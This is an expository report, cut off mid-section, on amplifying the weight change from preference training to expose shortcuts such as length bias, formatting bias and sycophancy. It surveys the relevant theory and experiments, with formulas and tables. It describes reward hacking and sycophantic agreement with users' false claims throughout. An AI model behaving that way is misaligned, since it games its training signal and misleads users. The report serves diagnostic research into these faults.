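# Amplifying a model's weight change to magnify and expose shortcuts learned in preference training

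## Shortcuts in preference training and what it means to amplify a weight change

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict ordinary text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Preference training is one part of this further training. It uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and it usually changes the weights only slightly.

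That movement is a list of numbers. Anyone with the models from before and after preference training can subtract the first from the second, multiply the difference and add the result back on. This gives a model that has gone further in the same direction with no more training. Researchers first tried this as a way to get better assistants using little computation. But preference training also teaches things its designers did not intend, such as long-windedness and flattery, and the multiplication amplifies these too. Exaggerating the change might therefore help reveal faults too faint to notice in the unamplified model.

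### From example answers to preferences

Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a higher probability. The resulting model is usually the *starting checkpoint*, the model as it was before the training stage under study.

The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard recipe, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, set out, developers next train a reward model: a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a score. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss that training tries to lower is

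−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Nothing in it refers to the reason for the choice.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, commonly with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Alone, this would push the assistant towards text the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting checkpoint. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective as expected reward minus β⁻¹ times the KL divergence, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Many other papers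 use β for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means a stronger penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the starting checkpoint. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF and the DPO family as overlapping members of one class, preference fine-tuning. They are alike for amplification, since both start at one set of weights and end at another nearby.

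### How a shortcut gets into the data

A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, is something that was correlated with the preferred answers in training and that the model learned instead of, or alongside, the intended quality. Length is the standard example. In the Anthropic preference data that Zhao and colleagues used, the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that only compared lengths would get those pairs right without using the answers' content. *Length bias* is the resulting preference for longer answers regardless of their quality.

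Formatting works in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted features of preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. Among human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words against 160 for rejected ones, and 39% contained a list against 32%. The gaps were wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge. Preferred answers there averaged 325 words against 239, and 43% contained bold text against 17%. GPT-4 also favoured emojis, while human voters showed little preference for them. These counts do not show that anyone chose an answer for its bullet points, since a fuller answer may need more of them, but a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

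Agreement with the user is a harder case. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and a common explanation is that people reward flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of human preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker signal. They graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this margin came from cases where the user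 was right. When users made mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points towards agreement in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

This weakens the explanation that annotators simply like flattery, but a model could still learn a shortcut. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement because the claims are correct and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

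### From the data to the reward model

Counting features in a dataset cannot separate the effect of a bullet point from the effect of the content around it. For each format, Zhang and colleagues therefore built 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the format removed. An unbiased judge should favour the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
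| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B (a DPO model) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The emoji column runs from 15% to 97%, so one reward model's bias is a poor guide to another's. The last row, Zephyr, is especially relevant here because its scores measure what preference training changed. Zephyr is a DPO model and has no reward model, so Zhang and colleagues scored answers by the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting checkpoint's. By this measure, preference training did not make Zephyr favour bold text or lists.

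Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with a preference dataset with the list and bold examples removed, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

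In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of the leaderboard and an older one built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either about as short or padded to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model was at chance when both answers were short but picked the correct one at a high rate when it was padded. Several of the newer models instead gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy, apparently because their developers had curated the training data against length. A length shortcut can therefore favor either longer or shorter answers, and amplifying the weight change of an assistant trained on one of these newer reward models might well make its answers shorter.

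Other biases were more uniform. All five models scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, and adding a hedge to the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also favoured some positions in a list of options, and their scores correlated weakly with the writing style of particular language models. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right unaided, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The best model sided with the user about 24% of the time, and the worst two did so 58% and 63% of the time.

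They also tried to remove each bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This helped considerably with length, hedging and position, but not with agreement. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also losing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. This result is for reward models and may not carry over to an assistant's weights. If it does, scaling up the weight change will increase both kinds of agreement together.

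### From the reward model to the assistant

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the training reward through behaviour its designers did not want. It is often easier than honest improvement, because a list is easier to add than insight. Zhang and colleagues trained assistants with their deliberately biased reward models and then counted how many answers used lists and bold text. DPO increased the share of both, even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, which keep generating new answers for the reward model to score, increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

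An older experiment studied which features a model learns when more than one would earn the reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used PPO to train GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text if it did not. In the basic version of training, a second, irrelevant feature, such as the word "review" before the rating, always accompanied the target, so the model could earn full reward by using either one.

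Whether GPT-2 came to rely on the target feature or the irrelevant one depended on *extractability*, meaning how easily a simple classifier could read the feature off the model's internal representations. The model used the target when it was easy to extract, but when the irrelevant feature was easier, it tended to use that unless the researchers included counterexamples (prompts with the irrelevant feature alone). Easy targets needed no counterexamples, but for harder ones, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% or, in the worst case, 50% of the training prompts before the model handled such prompts well.

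The experiment used a tiny model, one irrelevant feature at a time and no human preferences, and Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task. Length and bullet points are presumably among the easiest features for a model to extract, while truthfulness is harder, so the result gives some reason to expect the shortcuts that researchers have found.

### Scaling the weight change

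The *weight change*, or delta, is the trained model's weights minus the starting checkpoint's weights. *Weight amplification*, also called weight extrapolation, adds further copies of it to the trained model:

θ(α) = θ_trained + α (θ_trained − θ_start)

Here θ is the full list of weights, and the *amplification coefficient* α is the number of extra copies of the weight change added to the trained model. Suppose preference training moved a single weight from 1.00 to 1.02, a change of 0.02. With α = 0 the weight stays at 1.02, and with α = −1 it returns to 1.00, its value in the starting checkpoint. It becomes 1.03 with α = 0.5, 1.04 with α = 1, and 1.12 with α = 5. The same α applies to every weight, so a weight that training barely changed still barely moves, and α = 1 puts the model twice as far from its starting checkpoint as training did.

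This form of the formula comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, retitled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* in its final version (2025). They called the method ExPO and used it to improve released assistants. They also noted that the KL penalty helps keep the weight change small, which makes a modest extrapolation plausible.

A second version leaves the weights alone and works on the outputs. Before a language model produces probabilities it produces logits, one raw score per possible next token. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research note by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, defines

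logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

In *logit diff amplification*, the sampler runs both models on the text so far, combines their logits, draws a token, appends it and repeats. Suppose a user has asserted something false and the answer could open with "Yes" or "No". The starting checkpoint gives the two equal logits, while the trained model gives "Yes" a logit 0.2 higher, so sampling from the trained model picks "Yes" over "No" 55% of the time. With α = 5, the difference becomes 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the sampler picks "Yes" over "No" 77% of the time.

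*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that under logit amplification, the log-odds between any two tokens after the same text change linearly with α. The frequency of a whole answer is not guaranteed to change linearly, because each token alters the text on which the next depends. Under weight amplification, even the log-odds between two tokens are not guaranteed to do so, because logits are not a linear function of weights. The two methods may therefore produce different models even though they share a formula.

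Reichherzer and colleagues also change the weights in the opposite direction. They take a model with safety fine-tuning and move its weights back past the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from, to restore failures that the fine-tuning had suppressed. This is a different test from magnifying what training added. Their α = 4.5 corresponds to −5.5 in the formulas above.

The same α can also have different effects on different models. Goodfire used 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another. The larger value suited a model that was only 5% of the way through a training stage and had therefore hardly changed. The *coherence limit* is the value of α above which the model's text becomes incoherent, and it has to be found separately for each pair of models.

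The two methods also require different access. Weight amplification requires the full weights of two networks of the same shape, but it produces an ordinary model that takes no extra compute to run. When Zheng and colleagues looked for models to test in 2024, they found that the developers of well-known families such as LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen had released only the final weights, not the starting checkpoint. Logit diff amplification can work without direct access to the weights, but it requires both models' full next-token distributions on identical text and a shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens), and it must run both models for every token. Both methods are available to a model's developer but not to an outsider who sees only a chatbot's finished answers.

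### Two claims

Zheng and colleagues warned that their own amplification method magnifies shortcuts along with the intended behaviour, and gave length bias as an example. Testing whether this happens means measuring a shortcut at several values of α, which is difficult because the usual judges share the shortcuts. If GPT-4 favours long answers, an amplified model can win more comparisons by being wordier, so evaluators also report a *length-controlled win rate*, the share of comparisons a model wins after a statistical correction for answer length.

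The other claim, that amplification is a useful diagnostic, is much harder to establish. Even if amplification reliably lengthened answers, for example, nobody would need it to discover that a model is long-winded, because they could count the words in its normal answers. A diagnostic is useful when normal sampling shows too little, and Goodfire propose amplification for finding behaviour so rare that standard evaluations miss it. They add that it detects such behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is, since amplification inflates the frequency by design.

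The fault must also exist in the trained model, rather than being created by the amplification. To check this, researchers use *planted-behaviour models* (also called model organisms), which are deliberately trained to have a particular fault, so the correct answer is known. The subtraction also covers only one training stage. The Llama-3-8B assistant that Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO already tended to use lists and bold text before that training, so a weight change measured from that starting point captures only what DPO added to the tendency.

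## What theory predicts when a weight change is scaled up

How much an amplified model exaggerates a tendency depends on how its outputs change as the weights move further in the same direction. The simplest theory assumes that the outputs change in proportion to the weight change, so amplification would scale up every effect of training, including shortcuts, by the same factor.

### Scaling every shift equally

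Consider the log-odds between two possible next tokens. This is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it equals the difference between their logits. Call it ℓ, and write Δ for the weight change. At k times the weight change from the starting checkpoint, a Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ_start + kΔ) = ℓ(θ_start) + k (g·Δ) + ½k² (Δ·HΔ) + …

Here g is the gradient of ℓ at the starting checkpoint (how fast ℓ changes with each weight), and H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature (how fast the gradient changes). The trained model is at k = 1 and the amplified model is at k = 1 + α. If the outputs are nearly linear in the weights over this range, the k² term is negligible, so training shifts the log-odds by about g·Δ and amplification makes that shift about 1 + α times as large.

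The factor is the same for every pair of tokens after every text, whether or not the training was meant to cause the shift. With α = 2, an accidental shift of 0.1 towards opening with a compliment becomes 0.3, and an intended shift of 0.5 towards the correct date becomes 1.5. Zheng and colleagues justify ExPO with the same kind of expansion, applied to an overall alignment score.

Curvature matters more the further one extrapolates, because the linear term grows with k and the next term with k². If curvature contributes 5% as much as the linear term in the trained model, it contributes 15% as much at α = 2 and 30% as much at α = 5. So outputs can change almost linearly between the starting checkpoint and the trained model but curve noticeably beyond it.

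Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound this kind of error by comparing a fine-tuned network with a linearised copy, whose outputs follow the first-order expansion exactly. They add a training penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. The bound depends on how far the weights may move and how quickly the gradient changes nearby. Their proof assumes a squared-error loss, which standard preference training does not use, and they note that fine-tuning is not always close to linear. The KL penalty in RLHF is a less direct safeguard than their penalty because it limits changes in the outputs rather than the weights. The bound also relies on the weights staying close to their starting values, and amplification with α = 2 triples that distance.

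More detailed measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by a fixed rule, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual weights through training and fitted a straight line to each. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (R² > 0.7) for over 70% of the weights. The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts were about as linear. The pattern held across models, algorithms and learning rates, but when the same base model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, R² was typically about 0.4.

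These figures measure whether a model changes steadily over training steps, not whether its outputs are linear in the weights. The weights could follow a curved path during training while the log-odds still changed linearly along the straight line between the path's two ends. The researchers also split the change in one representative layer's output into first-order and second-order parts and found that the second-order part was small, which is closer to what the argument needs.

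Wang and colleagues attribute the steadiness to noise. A single reward for a whole answer gives little information about any one token, so only frequent patterns remain after averaging. In support of this, adding token-level noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582. It is unclear how far this explanation applies to preference training. PPO with a reward model also scores whole answers and might resemble the case they studied, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and might be more like supervised fine-tuning.

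They also extended the line through steps 0 and 300, which improved accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, until about step 900 (α = 2), after which accuracy fell. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which extrapolation also multiplies. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports an even steadier path, with R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices, after reducing each matrix's change to its single dominant direction. It also cites work arguing that movement along this direction need not be linear.

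### Amplification as training with a weaker penalty

Another argument starts from the training objective and does not need linearity in the weights. Suppose training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. For a prompt x, the best possible distribution over whole answers y is

π_trained(y|x) = π_start(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by π_start and taking logarithms gives

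log [π_trained(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The change in an answer's log-probability is therefore its reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Amplifying this change for whole answers gives

π_α ∝ π_trained (π_trained/π_start)^α = π_start (π_trained/π_start)^(1+α) ∝ π_start exp((1+α) r/β)

The amplified model has the same form as the trained model, with β/(1+α) in place of β, so it is the model that training would have produced with a weaker penalty. If β was 0.1, then α = 1 corresponds to training with β = 0.05, and α = 9 to training with β = 0.01.

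Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this result and used it to try out penalties without retraining. Their λ is 1 + α in this report's notation. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same identity to diffusion models, which are best known for producing images. It reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1, where the mixture stays between the two original models.

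The result connects amplification to reward hacking because amplification loosens the KL penalty, a safeguard against reward hacking, after training has finished. If the reward is the sum of a quality term and a shortcut term, the exponent multiplies both by 1 + α, which is the same equal scaling derived earlier in a different way.

Liu and colleagues tested the equivalence with a reward based only on length. They trained the language model T5-small to write summaries, then trained it further using PPO, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. They compared logit amplification at several strengths with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. Both methods earned more reward as the penalty weakened, and their summaries had similar lengths. The summaries also got worse, according to ratings by PaLM 2, a larger model. Since the reward doesn't depend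 on content, a model can earn full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Normalising over every possible answer is infeasible, so logit amplification renormalises after each token, which produces a different distribution. Suppose answers start with A or B equally often, and A has two equally likely endings. Training then quadruples the weight of one of A's endings before normalisation, which raises that answer's share from 25% to 57%. At α = 1, exact amplification would raise it to 84%, but token-by-token amplification raises it only to 81%, because the choice between A and B depends only on the average change in weight across A's endings. In general, token-by-token amplification gives too little weight to openings whose reward is concentrated in a few continuations.

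In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and again compared amplification with retraining. The two methods had similar win rates when PaLM 2 judged the summaries, even for α above 0. But as α grew, the amplified and retrained models differed more in how often they gave human-preferred summaries a higher probability than rejected ones, so models with similar win rates can still have different distributions.

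Amplifying weights adds the curvature problem. When Liu and colleagues combined the weights of Zephyr's two checkpoints instead of their logits, the model scored worse on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability.

The trained model is also never the exact optimum, because training stops after a limited number of steps and a network cannot represent every distribution. The derivation still holds for whole answers if we replace the real reward with an *implied reward*, defined as β log(π_trained/π_start). But the implied reward reflects everything training did to the model, including accidental side effects, so a fault that grows with α may never have raised the reward model's score.

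These failures can be hard to tell apart from reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also rewarded PaLM 2 for rewriting lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. In their published example, α = 1 gives a faithful paragraph. At α = 4, the output copies the arguments word for word, with stray characters between them. Copying is a plausible way to earn this reward, so training with a weaker penalty might produce it too, but the stray characters look more like a breakdown of the method.

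### Why a rare shortcut becomes so visible

Suppose preference training adds 1.0 to the log-odds that an answer is accurate and 1.0 to the log-odds that it flatters the user, and treat the two as independent. The starting checkpoint is accurate 70% of the time and flatters 2% of the time. Equal scaling then predicts these rates:

| α | Added to log-odds | Accurate | Flattering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
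| −1 (starting checkpoint) | 0 | 70% | 2% |
| 0 (trained model) | 1 | 86% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 13% |
| 2 | 3 | 98% | 29% |
| 4 | 5 | 99.7% | 75% |

Between the trained model and α = 2, flattery becomes more than five times as common, while accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points. Both received the same shift, but accurate answers were already common and had little room to increase. The change in accuracy looks as dramatic as the one in flattery if we count errors instead, since inaccurate answers fall from 14% to 2%.

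This is a good theoretical reason to expect amplification to work as a diagnostic. A reviewer reading 20 answers from the trained model would find about one that flatters, which is easy to dismiss, but at α = 2 they would find about six. But rapid growth is not evidence that training favoured the shortcut over accuracy, because any rare behaviour that training made slightly more likely, even a harmless one, would grow in the same way.

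Amplification makes behaviours that training made less likely even rarer. If a fault starts at 5% and training subtracts 1.0 from its log-odds, the trained model shows it 1.9% of the time. At α = 2 the rate falls to 0.3%. Amplification would therefore help to hide a fault that training had reduced but not removed.

### When a shortcut grows faster than equal scaling predicts

The example treats flattery as a single choice with a single reward, but flattering answers differ in many ways and earn different rewards. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens to a behaviour spread over many possible answers. Let g measure the behaviour, for example 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. With β still the weight of the penalty, their first theorem says that for each prompt

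E_trained[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where E is an average over answers and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training thus makes agreement more common exactly when, among the starting checkpoint's own answers, agreement goes with a higher exponentiated reward.

When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. If the starting checkpoint almost never agrees with a particular false claim, a modest reward for agreement will barely change how often it does.

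A related lemma shows that, as α increases, the frequency of the behaviour changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and r/β among the amplified model's answers at that α. Since r/β is the log-ratio of the trained and starting probabilities plus a constant, a developer could in principle estimate the rate at α = 0 from ordinary answers, without the reward model. This would take less work than amplifying, but it requires some answers that show the behaviour, so it helps least with the rare faults that amplification is meant to find.

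Strong optimisation changes the condition, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. The behaviour's log-odds are now

log(p/(1−p)) + log E[exp((1+α) r/β) | behaviour] − log E[exp((1+α) r/β) | no behaviour]

with both averages taken over the starting checkpoint's answers. If every answer within a group earns the same reward, this reduces to equal scaling. Now suppose instead that r/β follows a normal distribution within each group. The added log-odds become (1+α)m + ½(1+α)²v, where m is the difference between the groups' means and v the difference between their variances. Three invented cases, all starting from 2% flattery, show how much this can matter:

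| Difference in means, m | Difference in variances, v | Trained model | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.3% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5.3% | 29% |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 5.3% | 2% |

The trained models flatter equally often, but after amplification they flatter at very different rates. Amplification can therefore magnify some shortcuts more than others. A shortcut grows unusually fast when rewards vary more among answers that contain it than among answers that don't, and it can shrink when they vary less.

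Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which amplification reverses training's effect on agreement. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn a very high reward. If 1% of corrections earn 10 and 1/β = 0.3, training raises agreement from 50% to 53%. Doubling the strength, which is equivalent to α = 1, cuts it to 27%, because the rare high-reward corrections now outweigh the agreeing answers. Amplifying this model would therefore suggest that training had made it less sycophantic, when it had made it slightly more so.

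Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

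The agreeing and correcting answers came from giving the model different instructions, so some of the measured gap may reflect tone instead of agreement. The split between prompts still matters when using amplification to look for sycophancy, because the amplified model might flatter more on some questions and less on others, and an average over all of them could show almost no change.

### More optimisation, more shortcut

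The covariance condition also implies that a feature can spread even if the reward model penalizes it, as long as the starting checkpoint's better answers tend to contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to have this property. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model gave either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a preference pair.

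Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not biased towards the word itself. But a reward model trained on these pairs learned the shortcut and gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such comparisons.

More optimisation then made the shortcut more common. PPO and DPO each raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-N sampling raised it from 0.20 to 0.60 as N went from 1 to 16. We would expect a smaller rise from best-of-N, because choosing among 16 answers can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, while PPO and DPO have no such cap. Answer quality also rose with the bias, as measured by wins in comparisons against the original model's answers.

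These experiments varied the amount of training or selection and did not scale a weight change, so they are relevant to amplification only through the β/(1+α) argument. By the end of training, every answer already has the fault, so amplification would reveal nothing new. A fairer test would amplify the weight change at an early checkpoint, when the word was still uncommon.

The controls support the covariance explanation. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased answers only slightly better than the others, best-of-N sampling still raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the bias did not rise. They also tried four outside reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The bias increased anyway, because the answers that mentioned AI were better and so scored higher overall. A developer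 who amplified an assistant trained this way and found the word everywhere would probably blame the reward model for favoring it, and would be wrong.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the engineered link between quality and bias in the starting model. Hahm and colleagues also used the biased preference data to train reward models for two ordinary models without that link, then ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the bias had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

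## Experiments on preference-trained models: longer answers and better scores

The most direct evidence of how strongly amplification affects a real assistant comes from the ExPO study, which Zheng and colleagues posted in April 2024 and published at the ACL conference in July 2025. They tried amplification on nearly forty preference-trained models. They wanted to make training cheaper, not to find faults, so they recorded answer length for only some of the models and didn't measure sycophancy.

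### Why they expected it to work

Zheng and colleagues started from the idea that preference training teaches a model little new and so barely changes its weights. They checked this on Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model with seven billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by 0.988 on a standard measure of distance, and DPO had then moved them by only 0.036, about 28 times less.

Zheng and colleagues also mixed the weights of starting checkpoints and trained models in various proportions, which corresponds to α between −1 and 0. The mixtures wrote fluent answers, and their average reward rose steadily as the share of the trained model grew. Zheng and colleagues took this as support for the linear approximation behind ExPO. The support is fairly weak, because every mixture lies between two models that already work, while amplification goes beyond the trained model.

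### How a reward model chose α

For each model, the researchers tried several values of α, generated answers to 1,000 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback (a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4) and scored the answers with a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the α with the highest average score. For one partly trained model, α = 2 was much better than no amplification and α = 4 was worse than none, so they tried 1 and 3, then 2.5, which they kept. The five trials took about half an hour on one GPU.

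This procedure could bias any conclusion about length, because if RM-Mistral-7B overrates long answers, the search will favour values of α that produce them. Nobody seems to have published a length test of this reward model, but the bias is common. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrected reward models' scores for length and improved accuracy for nearly all the models it tested.

The search can also stop very close to the coherence limit. For another partly trained model, α = 0.5 gave the best score and α = 0.6 scored below the unamplified model. Past the limit, answers become abnormally long because the model writes gibberish or never stops. A few such answers could raise the average length at the chosen α without reflecting a learned tendency to write long answers.

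### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues then amplified twelve open assistants with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights, trying α from 0.1 to 0.5. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4.

| Model | Preference training | α | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
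| Zephyr-7B-alpha | DPO | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 |
| Tulu-2-7B | DPO | 0.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | DPO | 0.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-70B | DPO | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 |
| Snorkel-7B | Repeated DPO | 0.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated DPO | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 |
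| Starling-7B-alpha | RLHF | 0.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 |
| Starling-7B-beta | RLHF | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | RLHF | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | RLHF | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | RLHF | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 |

All twelve models improved on both measures. They also improved on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of ten, but only by 0.12 points on average and 0.37 at most. For seven of the twelve, the search chose the largest α in its range, so a larger α might have scored even better.

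For every model, amplification raised the raw win rate more than the length-controlled win rate. The average gains were 4.4 and 2.1 points, respectively. InternLM2-20B gained 10.1 points before controlling for length but only 2.4 after, while Tulu-2-70B gained 7.6 before and 4.5 after.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the baseline's, and the instruction. It then estimates what the win rate would be if the two lengths were equal. A raw rate above the corrected one therefore suggests that length was helping the model, as it was for InternLM2-20B even before amplification. Tulu-2-70B's raw rate, by contrast, was almost six points below its corrected rate. Amplification raised the raw rate relative to the corrected one in all twelve models,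 as we would expect if it made their answers longer.

But the size of the gap is a poor measure of length bias, because it depends both on how much longer the answers became and on how strongly GPT-4 Turbo favours length. The paper does not give these twelve models' answer lengths, so the two cannot be separated. If some answers grew because they covered more of the question, the correction also removes part of a real improvement. It does not remove any advantage from bold text or lists, which GPT-4 Turbo also favours.

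Percentage points can also mislead. Tulu-2-70B's raw gain was smaller than InternLM2-20B's in percentage points but larger in log-odds (about 0.50 versus 0.42). Measured in log-odds, Tulu-2-70B kept about half of its gain after the correction, and InternLM2-20B kept just over a quarter.

The share of the raw gain that a model keeps may vary with the type of training. The five models trained with a single round of DPO kept 64% of their average raw gain in points, and the five trained with RLHF kept 35%. This could mean that training against a reward model makes the weight change push more toward longer answers. However, the RLHF models come from only two families, and one of the models, InternLM2-7B, kept 58% of its raw gain.

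### Less training and more amplification

The controlled experiments are more informative because Zheng and colleagues trained the models themselves, all from the same checkpoint. They followed the recipe for Zephyr-7B-DPO, which trains for 478 steps, one full pass through about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They stopped other runs after 10%, 20% and 40% of that pass and amplified each resulting model.

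| Share of training steps | α | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

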